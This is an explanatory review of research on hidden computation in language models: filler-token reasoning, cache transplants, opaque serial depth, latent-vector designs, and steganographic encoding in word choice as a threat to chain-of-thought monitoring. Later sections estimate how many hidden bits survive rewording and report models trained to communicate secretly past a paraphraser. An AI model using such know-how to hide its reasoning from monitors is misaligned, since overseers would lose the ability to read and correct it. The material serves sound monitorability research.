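Baldelli and colleagues use this cat-and-dog style of argument to derive a theorem that is too strong as worded. According to the theorem, no model that sees only the public conversation can guarantee both that the transcript leaves the secret undetermined and that every reply fits one fixed secret. But a model that always plays "cat" meets both conditions, because "dog" also fits three blanks and every reply is correct for "cat". The proof compares two secrets that share a transcript, so it applies only when the secret can vary while the transcript stays the same.

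They nearly make this point in an appendix, where they note that a model with a fixed prompt and no random draws would always settle on the same secret. Even with some randomness, the models strongly favoured certain words. GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", and GPT-OSS 20B most often revealed "python".

A model could commit to a word without writing it down, as long as it computes the word from the conversation. It might compute "planet" from the opening request, keep it in the cache, and check each guess against it. The word could vary from user to user if it depended on details such as how they phrased the request. But a cache rebuilt from the same conversation would produce "planet" again, and anyone with the weights could find the word by running the model on the transcript.

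*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether models do this. The researchers asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, added an acknowledgement that the model had done so, and then asked about a single number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 7?" They asked about each number 200 times, always in a new conversation. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers should add up to 1. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they said no to almost everything.

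Huang and colleagues expect a total near 1 from a model with a fixed number in mind. The proof allows a stricter test. Because the conversation before the question is worded the same every time, a number held in the cache would also be the same every time, and the model should always say yes to that number and never to any other. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o failed this test despite a total of 1.085. It said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20%, to 8 in 12.5%, and to most other numbers at lower rates.

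With the sampling temperature at 0.1, which removes most of the randomness, the same model output "yes" for 7 in 89.5% of trials. That doesn't show that it had selected 7 before the question. A low temperature turns any moderate preference for "yes" into a nearly certain "yes", and that preference could have formed when the model processed the 7.

Contradictions in longer games are only weak evidence that a model has no stored object. In another experiment, GPT-4o had to answer up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When Huang and colleagues told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5%, so the lack of a stored object can't explain most of its contradictions.

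### Measuring links between reasoning steps

A chain of thought has no secret word to check, so researchers look for links by removing a step and measuring what changes later. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 attempts by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at hard math problems, each about 144 sentences long. For each sentence, they masked attention so that no later token could attend to it in any layer or head. They left the text unchanged and recorded the model's predictions at each later token.

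Let $p_k$ be the normal prediction at token $k$, meaning the model's probabilities for every possible token there, and let $\tilde{p}_k$ be the prediction with sentence $i$ masked. The effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $j$ is the average over the tokens of $j$:

$$\mathrm{effect}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|j|}\sum_{k \in j} \log D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_k, \tilde{p}_k)$$

where $|j|$ is the number of tokens in sentence $j$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions.

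In one example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits at four binary digits each. At sentence 12 it began to check this answer, then converted the number to decimal (419,430) and got 19. The masking scores linked sentence 12 to sentence 43, where the model found that the answers disagreed, and to sentence 66, where it explained that the leading zero of the first digit does not count. A reader would see the same links in the text.

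Bogdan and colleagues compared the scores with a second method that leaves the model's attention unchanged. They had the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a given sentence onwards, and checked whether a later sentence still appeared when the given one had a different meaning. The two methods agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because rewriting also captures effects that pass through the sentences in between, while masking keeps those sentences fixed.

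Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete a step's tokens instead of masking them. Their method, AttriCoT, runs the shortened text through the model and measures the average log probability per token of each later step as the model originally wrote it. It then fits a linear model:

$$S_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, z_\tau$$

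Here $S_t$ is the average log probability of step $t$, $z_\tau$ is 1 if the earlier step $\tau$ is present and 0 if it is deleted, and $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of step $\tau$ to step $t$. The full version has similar terms for the parts of the question. If deleting step 4 lowers the average for step 9 from −0.3 to −1.5, the importance is 1.2. By default the method deletes one step at a time, so the fitted values are little more than these drops. The fit becomes useful when some runs delete two steps at once.

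The two scores can differ for the same removed step. Suppose the model wrote "19" with probability 0.6, and removing an earlier step doesn't change that probability but moves the remaining probability from "20" to "18". The KL divergence reflects this change, but AttriCoT's score does not because it depends only on the token the model wrote.

Wei and colleagues tested both methods by deleting the steps that each method ranked as most important and measuring how far the log probability of the later step fell. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT did between 3% and 19% better than the stronger version of the masking method, depending on the model. It also did better on the other four datasets, except for one model on logic puzzles. But the test favours AttriCoT because it uses the same deletions and log probabilities that AttriCoT uses to score steps.

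### Do the scores match the visible argument?

If these masking scores tracked the argument in the text, a high score with no visible link might point to a hidden dependency. To test how well the scores do this, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, devised a scheme for marking which earlier steps each step draws on, and how. For example, one step may follow from another by calculation, carry out a plan, or correct a mistake. Pairs of annotators working separately on 31 reasoning texts agreed closely on the links, with a reliability score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used language models to mark up 1,260 more texts.

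Lee and colleagues tested whether the masking scores could predict the marked links in QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. The scores did better than chance, but not significantly better than a rule that ignores the content and picks the nearest earlier steps. That rule is hard to beat because QwQ's texts had 456 steps on average, and across the study a typical step had only one or two links to earlier ones, many of them close by. They conclude that distance accounts for most of the match between the scores and the links.

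Errors in the marked links may have weakened the match. The automatic system scored only 0.65 out of 1 for finding and labelling links on the texts that people had annotated. The comparison also covered only the masking scores, so AttriCoT might do better or worse. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a table of such scores as a record of how the steps in an argument are linked.

### Why a mismatch does not locate the link

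Masking a sentence puts the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, which makes the scores harder to interpret. They do not on their own establish that the steps communicate in some way the text conceals. Suppose the masked sentence occupies positions 51 to 70. No later token can attend to it in any layer, so nothing from it can reach them. If the software rescales the remaining attention weights to add up to 1, the later vectors are the same as if the sentence had been deleted and the later tokens had kept their original position numbers. The next token is still number 71, although the nearest earlier token it can attend to is number 50. Ordinary text has no such gaps, and in many current models the distance between two tokens affects how strongly one attends to the other.

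Deleting the sentence closes the gap. The next token becomes number 51, and the cache is the one the model would build if somebody typed the shortened text. But that text can still be odd. If the next sentence begins "Multiplying that by 3", the word "that" now refers to nothing. A large change in the model's predictions might mean that it needed the number in the missing sentence, or only that the passage no longer makes sense. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the model process unusual information of this sort.

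The same problem affects other ways of changing a model's activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods produce activations unlike those that occur naturally. This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the rest of the network, but it can also activate a mechanism that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that researchers have no independent record of which interventions succeed for the right reason, so an expected result may not support a claim about how the model normally works.

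Researchers can at least measure how unusual the altered activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of intervention on Gemma 3 and reported that the altered vectors stayed within the range of normal variation. Attention masking was used elsewhere in the study but was not one of the three, so the result doesn't show whether masked activations also stay within that range.

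Even a perfectly reliable score would not show how one step influences another. If removing step 4 has a large effect on step 9 but a reader sees no connection, the wording of step 4 might contain a code, or the model might have computed something while processing step 4 and used it at step 9. Step 4 might also have introduced a symbol or layout that step 9 repeats, which matters for predicting tokens but not for the argument. Removing step 4 removes both its wording and the calculations at its positions, so the score is the same in all three cases.

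A low score is ambiguous too. If step 6 repeats the result of step 4, the model can get that result from either step, so removing step 4 alone may change little even though the argument depends on the result.

To separate the wording from the computation, researchers have to change one and keep the other. They can reword a step without changing its meaning, which should disrupt a code in the wording but leave most calculations on the content intact. They can also keep the tokens and replace the cache entries computed at them, as Lorup did with whole caches. Or they can give the model tokens that state nothing, such as a row of dots, and see whether the extra positions help.

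## Can a model do useful work at tokens that say nothing?

Some models answer more questions correctly when a row of dots separates the question from the answer. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The same 50 dots placed after every question cannot encode a message, so they are the clearest counterexample to the argument that every hidden dependency must lie in word choice.

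The cache entries at the dots vary with the question, because each dot can attend to it. After "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", a model could retrieve 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them in time to answer 80. A reader would see only dots before the answer, because the model would not have written down these steps.

### From toy tasks to large models

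*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) traces the evidence. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with dots and found no benefit. A year later, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman) showed that small transformers could learn to use dots on toy tasks, but only if their training included worked reasoning whose parts could be computed in parallel. Greenblatt then found that recent commercial models benefit without such training. With 300 counting numbers as filler, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts rose from 18% to 34%.

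Brauer and colleagues tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They told the models to answer immediately, without reasoning, and gave them five solved examples that contained the same kind of filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two-fact addition | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
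| Letter position | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Equations | Value of 3da − 79, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations. Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet helped about equally on one-fact addition, while the same numbers or letters in scrambled order did about 10 points worse. Filler before the question did not help. A simple explanation is that the causal mask prevents filler tokens from attending to a question that comes after them.

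The model can also produce the filler itself. When told to write filler instead of words, Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting numbers, compared with 28.7% without filler.

### Reading numbers from the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results using the logit lens. This method takes a residual vector from the middle of the network and applies the calculation the model normally uses to score tokens after its last layer. This ranks the vocabulary at each layer and position.

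When DeepSeek V3 had to add numbers from two facts and was given ten dots, the first number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum didn't, so the model had apparently retrieved both facts but failed to add them.

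Brauer and colleagues also built a method that, unlike that analysis, does not require knowing which numbers to look for. It applies the logit lens to every dot, in the upper half of the layers, and subtracts each token's average probability across all questions, which removes tokens that are always prominent. It then adds up what remains and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model reads this list, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was computing.

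On the equations, the method worked without the reader model. An intermediate value in DeepSeek V3's calculation was among the top two numbers on the list in 82.1% of the questions the model had answered correctly. On two-fact addition, both numbers took the top two places in only 35.2%, and using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reader model raised this to 82.3%.

Some of that improvement comes from Sonnet's own inference. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in each list with random ones, Sonnet still found both in 39.2% of cases. It could probably work them out from other words on the list. For example, one list had the Chinese word for boron at the top, and boron's atomic number is 5. But those words also came from the model's activations. When the researchers gave Sonnet a list from a different question, it never named the right pair in its top two guesses.

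### Moving the results to another question

A number can be readable at a dot without affecting the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested whether such numbers affect the answer by transplanting cache entries in DeepSeek V3. They formed 500 pairs of one-fact questions, each followed by 100 dots. The questions in a pair added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 20 and the atomic number of silicon plus 20. They replaced the cache entries at the dots of one question, the target, with those from the same positions in the other, the donor. They left the target's question and the cache entries for its tokens unchanged.

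The donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 in the model's list of likely next tokens. The model gave that answer in 13% of all pairs, and in 22% of the pairs where it had originally got the donor's question right and the target's wrong.

So the content at the dots influences the answer but usually doesn't decide it. One likely reason is that the answer position can still attend directly to the target's question. In one middle layer, the question received up to 15.8% of that position's attention without filler and 3–4% with filler, while 100 dots received 18%.

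On the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 across 409 pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but only 6.4% of the answers became the donor's. Most of the changes therefore broke the calculation without replacing it. Damage alone could change an answer, so the donor's answer rising in rank is better evidence that the dots carry specific results.

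The one-fact experiment leaves open what moved, because the donor's dots could hold the retrieved fact, the finished sum, or both. A test on two-fact addition is more precise. In 405 pairs, the questions shared the second element and differed in the first. With 50 dots there were 53 filler positions, and at 12 of them the logit lens gave the first number in more than 15% of examples. Brauer and colleagues transplanted different sets of positions:

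| Positions transplanted | Places the donor's answer rose | Answer became the donor's |
|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the first number was readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0% |

Twelve positions gave 93% of the full effect, while more than 36 of the others gave little. For pairs that differed in the second element, 16 positions gave 85%. The model evidently uses the numbers at roughly the positions where the logit lens detects them.

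### Why a rebuild restores the numbers

The donor's entries came from an ordinary run, so running the donor's question and dots again would recover them, apart from rounding. If the model had retrieved 74 and 6 for tungsten and carbon, it would retrieve them again at the same dots. A rebuild from the dots alone would lose both numbers, because the entries at the dots also depend on the question. To reproduce the target's cache after a transplant, someone would therefore need the donor's question too.

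These experiments also separate the wording from the computation in both ways described in the previous section. Transplanting cache entries while keeping the tokens the same moves the answer towards the donor's. Replacing the dots with counting numbers changes the tokens, but the benefit remains. If the wording carried a code, the transplants would leave the answer unchanged and replacing the dots would remove the benefit.

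### Where filler does not help

The benefit is far from universal. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. Each test used 1,000 problems and ten solved examples, with the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. These are seven of the models:

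| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

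The largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is the least reliable. The model's provider does not let users write the start of the model's answer, so the researchers couldn't stop it from reasoning in words. They discarded the replies that contained such reasoning, which probably removed the harder problems.

The choice of filler matters too. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, and the best one depended on the model, the task and the number of solved examples. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers and wrote at length. Further training with reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B strong preferences for certain fillers but no lasting advantage from using them.

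Not every accuracy gain from filler tokens comes from hidden reasoning. When the prompt had no solved examples, adding counting numbers as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication from 57.3% to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then prevented the filler from attending to anything before it, and accuracy was still 60.7%. This made the filler's cache entries the same for every question, so they couldn't hold anything about the problem. The filler may have helped by changing how the answer position spread its attention, or by moving the answer to a later position. An accuracy gain is therefore weaker evidence than the transplants that the model computes something about the question at the filler tokens.

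Filler can also help a model with a task that its answers don't reveal. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the products it gave was unchanged. This condition is easy to check, since a product is odd exactly when the last digits of both numbers are odd. Filler gave no significant gain on two harder conditions, which involved remainders after dividing by 3 and by 7.

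### Dots add positions, not layers

Dots can't give a model unlimited hidden reasoning, because each layer of an ordinary transformer can use only what the layer below has produced. A result that first appears after layer 40 at one dot can affect later dots only from layer 41 upwards. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so however many dots it processes, a chain of steps that each need the previous result can pass through at most 61 layers before the model produces its next token.

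Writing out an intermediate result lets the model use more than 61 layers in sequence. When it writes "74", that result enters the first layer at the next position and can go through all 61 layers again. Three hundred tokens of reasoning therefore allow up to 300 × 61 = 18,300 layers in sequence, while 300 dots chosen in advance allow only 61 because the model's results don't affect which token comes next.

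Brauer and colleagues' readings on the equations are consistent with this. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 forms the intermediate values in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

Extra positions can still shorten some calculations. For example, a model might be given a table listing the next town on a route for each of 1,000 towns, and have to work out where a traveller will be after 256 moves. Following the route one move at a time takes 256 lookups, each depending on the last, which is too many for 61 layers if each lookup takes a layer. With enough positions, a network could work out where two moves lead from every town, then four, and so on, doubling each round to reach 256 in eight rounds.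 Neither set of filler experiments tested whether language models can do this.

Other problems probably have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow networks of operations cannot solve certain planning problems that a longer step-by-step calculation can. For hard tasks of this kind, a model has to put some intermediate results into tokens.

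They also propose a way to measure the limit. Counting layers is imprecise because designs disagree about what a layer is, so they break the network into operations that take at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, for example, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two totals. A model's opaque serial depth is the longest chain of such operations between points that people can read, in the shallowest network of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding the shallowest one is usually infeasible, so in practice they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3-4B reading $T$ tokens, the bound is

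$$6036 + 10 \log_2 T$$

At the model's maximum length this comes to 6,206 operations. Doubling the text adds only ten, so even a very long row of dots hardly changes the depth.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, apply a similar measure to open models that reason in text. None of the models has a depth above 17,000, and depth depends mostly on the number of layers. They count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human material in its initial training, even if later training makes the reasoning hard to follow. A low depth therefore limits how much a model can compute between tokens, but doesn't guarantee that people can understand the tokens.

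A key-value cache does not change the measure, which depends on the function the model computes, not on whether the software stores or recomputes the intermediate values.

### Feeding a vector back instead of a token

Some designs remove the limit by returning a vector to the first layer without turning it into a token. In Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in December 2024, the model takes its final hidden vector and uses it as the next input, in place of a token's embedding. If $P$ is the prompt, the vectors follow

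$$h_{k+1} = F(P, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

The designer chooses how many of these steps the model takes before it writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Each step passes through every layer, so 1,000 steps have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single pass, as Sheffield and colleagues note.

Coconut's latent steps involve no randomness. The prompt and the weights determine $h_1$, which together with them determines $h_2$, and so on. The same prompt and number of latent steps always produce the same vectors and the same cache, apart from rounding. Ordinary reasoning includes random draws, which the tokens record. The latent steps have no draws to record, but a person reading the transcript can't see the reasoning done in them.

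Determinism therefore doesn't guarantee that people can read a model's reasoning. The cache of such a model adds no Shannon information to the prompt, the weights and the number of steps, as in an ordinary transformer. The two differ in how much calculation separates the visible text from the result.

Rebuilding the cache is also harder in practice with latent vectors. The tokens of written reasoning are all available from the start, so the software can process them together, but it has to compute latent vectors one after another. Rounding may also matter more, because a vector that the model feeds back carries its errors into the next step, while choosing a token discards small errors unless the top two scores are nearly tied.

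The result would change if a designer added random noise to each vector. Two runs on the same prompt could then follow different reasoning, and the cache would hold a choice that no token records, which cannot happen in an ordinary transformer. Reproducing the run would require the noise or the random seed that generated it.

### Later designs

*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds a vector back to itself as it writes tokens. Earlier vectors stay available through the cache, so the model can reason in text and in vectors in parallel. Training computes the vectors for a whole text together, in repeated passes that each take the previous pass's results as input. The paper reports that the vectors stop changing after three passes.

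In principle, the hidden channel can build up a chain of computation as long as the text. But if three passes already give the final vectors, a network three times as deep could produce them in one pass. This suggests that the models in those experiments made little use of longer chains, although models trained differently might.

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. Two loops double the depth, but the depth still has a fixed limit because no vector returns to the first layer at the next position. Some reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses this design. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that looping is less worrying than a hidden state that accumulates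 over a whole reply.

That reassurance may not hold, depending on how the loops share the cache. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, considers looped models in which an early loop at one position can read keys and values from a late loop at an earlier position. Results could move from the top of the network back towards the bottom without passing through a token. Sheffield and colleagues agree that the depth would then grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A row of dots would add serial steps as well as positions, and 300 dots could support a long chain of hidden steps. MBaert adds that the public statements about Astra don't describe its cache or specify whether the depth applies to one token or to a whole reply.

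Greater depth doesn't always make a model unreadable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises many tokens in parallel and passes hidden vectors from one revision to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, because researchers can often work out what the vectors encode. The paper warns that this may not hold for later models, especially after large amounts of training that rewards only the final result. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for decoding vectors can fully replace readable text, and expect them to become less effective as models grow.

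## Can word choice carry content that the model reads and people miss?

Word choice can carry content that people miss, because most sentences leave the writer some free choices. A model can write "so" or "therefore", and a reader will hardly notice which. If the choice reflects an intermediate result that the model uses later, the model is doing encoded reasoning, which means the wording carries part of the reasoning in a form people don't see. The experiments with filler tokens showed that a hidden dependency doesn't need such a code, but they leave open whether models use one in ordinary sentences.

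### How much twenty choices can hold

Suppose a text has 20 places where two wordings are equally likely and mean the same thing. It then has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible versions, and the choice of version can convey up to 20 bits. That is enough for the five-digit passcode in the MEMENTO experiment, which required 16.6 bits.

Uneven choices hold less. If a model normally writes "so" nine times in ten, and the text has to keep to that habit in order to look normal, each choice carries at most

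$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and twenty of them carry about 9.4 bits. The total falls further if one choice restricts another, as when a writer avoids using the same word twice in a row.

These figures are upper limits. When the software draws each wording at random, the twenty even choices record 20 bits about the random numbers and nothing about the problem. The wording can carry a result only if the model's probabilities depend on that result. For example, "so" is a weak signal of answer A if the model writes it more often when it favours A, but no signal if the model writes it half the time whatever it has worked out.

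### Writing a signal, reading it and needing it

A signal in the wording creates a hidden dependency only if the model later reads the signal and its answer depends on it. A tired person's handwriting may get worse, and an expert might be able to tell from it that the writer was tired, but the writer doesn't read it to find that out. Similarly, a model's wording could reveal something about its internal state without affecting its reasoning.

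A model often doesn't need to encode results in its word choice, because later positions can get unwritten results through attention. Such a code becomes useful when a calculation has more sequential steps than the layers allow, so some intermediate results have to go into tokens. The model can write these results openly, where a reader can follow the calculation, or encode them in the phrasing of sentences about something else, which allows the same number of extra steps without the reader seeing them.

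A code in word choice could also preserve information after the original text is deleted. In the Hangman experiments, models lost their secret word because the software removed the reasoning in which they had chosen it. A model that had encoded the word in the phrasing of its public replies could have recovered it on the next turn.

### Concealment, drift and traces

Wording can come to carry more than it states without any intention to hide. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, separates steganography, in which the text reads normally and has a further meaning hidden in it, from linguistic drift, in which the model gradually develops its own way of using words. Drifted text looks strange, so a reader at least knows that something is missing. Steganographic text gives no such warning. (Schulz adds a further possibility, reasoning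 with concepts so unfamiliar that people can't follow them even though nothing is in code.)

Drift could arise from ordinary training. Developers often reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer but not for keeping its reasoning readable. If they also penalise length to save computing costs, training encourages the model to compress its language. Many training methods penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits drift. Schulz points out that this penalty could favour steganography instead, because hiding meaning in normal-looking sentences hardly changes the model's visible behaviour.

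A model could also learn to conceal its reasoning without planning to. If developers train it against a monitor that penalises certain thoughts in the reasoning, they reward any version of the model that behaves the same way without showing those thoughts. A model could in principle decide to hide its reasoning, but as of October 2025 Schulz knew of no case in which one had done so without instructions.

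Deliberate concealment would require control over the reasoning text, and models have fairly little. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning and found that they did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly. Because drift requires no control, these results count less against it than against a deliberate code.

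Finally, word choice can carry statistical traces of everything in a model's context, because all of it shifts the model's probabilities a little, even words unrelated to the current sentence. For example, a model that has just read about cats may pick slightly different numbers when asked for a random list. These traces arise without anyone designing them, and the model doesn't necessarily use them.

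### Rewording the reasoning

If a model relies on a code in its phrasing, rewording the text should destroy the code and lower the model's accuracy. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-weight model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model, which was not given the question, reworded the beginning of the reasoning. The original model then continued from the reworded text and answered. They reworded only the beginning because the last steps almost always contain the answer, which the model would have repeated.

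Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost every task, no matter how much of the reasoning the researchers reworded. They concluded that the benefit of reasoning was unlikely to come from information carried in its phrasing.

Reasoning improved accuracy too little on most of the tasks to leave much to explain. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than five points on six of the other tasks, and it lowered accuracy on the last. The chains were also short, averaging four sentences. A model that writes thousands of words and has had long training on its own reasoning has far more room for a code and more opportunity to learn one. The result is therefore good evidence about the tested model on algebra problems, but weak evidence about current models.

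Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, first showed that a model can benefit from a code. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to use a simple one in a task where it had to infer a user's political leanings to give an answer the user would like. The model was more accurate with the code than when it answered directly. This advantage disappeared when they trained the model to use the same phrases at random, so it came from the link between phrase and result, not from the extra words. Even with direct training, two of the six attempts failed to produce a model that used the code accurately.

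They then measured how much hidden information survives rewording. One program hid a random message in an answer, a weaker model reworded the answer, and a second program tried to recover the message. If a message has $n$ bits and comes through intact a fraction $f$ of the time, they estimate the number of bits that get through as

$$C = n - h(f) - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1)$$

Here $h(f)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $f$ and $1-f$, which is 0.47 bits when $f$ is 0.1. The formula treats every failure as a total loss. For a 30-bit message that survives one time in ten, it gives about 2.5 bits. This is slightly less than $30 \times 0.1 = 3$ bits because the receiver can't be sure which messages arrived intact. Partly damaged messages might still be useful, so the true figure could be higher.

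Under the right conditions, rewording the text limited even the best method tested to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte. A kilobyte is roughly 170 English words, so a 20-bit signal would need more than 1,100 words. But 20,000 tokens of reasoning come to about 80 kilobytes, which would still leave room for some 240 bits. Whether that matters depends on how much information the hidden calculation needs to have stored in the text.

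The limit also holds only if no model can find a better method than the researchers did. Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues trained two models to communicate secretly through a model that reworded their messages, and that the models succeeded under enough training pressure. Rewording is therefore a stronger test of a model that has never trained against it.

### Training on reworded reasoning

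Two years later, Roger examined Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). A model may reason less well when it continues from text that doesn't look like its own, which complicates the obvious experiment of rewording each paragraph as Claude writes it and letting it continue from the reworded version. In an early trial, asking Claude to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%, even with no rewording.

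Roger therefore tested the reasoning on a different model. An early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had produced 10,000 pieces of correct mathematical reasoning, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded into a more standard style. Roger then trained the base model, Claude 3.7 before it had learned to reason at length, on either the original or the reworded texts. If the original phrasing had carried essential steps, the model trained on the reworded texts should have done worse.

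On 1,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the two models had very similar accuracy. A model trained to leave its reasoning blank did poorly, as did one trained to count to 3,000 before answering. The reasoning text therefore helped in a way that extra positions could not, and most of that benefit remained when the wording changed.

Some variants gave less clear results. When the rewording model worked on the text in separate pieces, the style was less consistent and accuracy was lower, particularly in smaller models. Deleting 20% of the words at random also lowered accuracy a great deal, but equally for original and reworded texts, which suggests the models had trouble learning from damaged text in general.

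Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, object that either outcome of such a test has two readings:

| Result | If the original text contained a code | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Both models do equally well | The code survived rewording, or the new model never learned to use it | The plain meaning did all the work |
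| The model trained on reworded text does worse | Rewording destroyed the code | Rewording removed ordinary steps, or made the text harder to learn from |

The main weakness in Roger's result is that the base model may never have learned the code. Claude 3.7 learned to reason over a long period of reinforcement learning, while the base model saw only 10,000 examples. If the base model missed the code in the original texts, both versions of it would rely on the plain meaning and score the same. The experiment shows that the plain meaning is enough to teach a model to do well on these problems, but it is less direct evidence about what Claude was using when it wrote the texts.

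A small difference in accuracy can also understate how much a code contributes. If rewording broke only a fifth of the signals, and each contributed about equally, a code that added ten points of accuracy would produce a gap of two points. Anthropic acknowledges several of these problems and limits its conclusion to mathematics, where a model would gain little by hiding anything.

### Comparing what two readers can do

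Anwar and colleagues propose giving the same unaltered reasoning to both the model that wrote it and a trusted model of similar ability that can't decode any code the first model might use. If the text contains a code, it should help the first model more than the trusted one.

Let $X$ be the task, $Z$ the reasoning text and $Y$ the correct answer. The gain for a reader is the accuracy it reaches with the text minus the accuracy it reaches without:

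$$I(Z \to Y) = U(Y \mid X, Z) - U(Y \mid X)$$

This extends the idea of usable information, with accuracy or some other score $U$ in place of bits. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, and its normalised form divides by the writer's gain:

$$\Delta = I_{\text{writer}} - I_{\text{outsider}}, \qquad \tilde{\Delta} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{outsider}}}{I_{\text{writer}}}$$

If the text raises the writer's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the outsider's from 50% to 60%, the gains are 40 and 10 points. The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, so the outsider misses three quarters of the text's usefulness to the writer. Both readers must answer immediately, without reasoning first, so that neither can solve the problem afresh.

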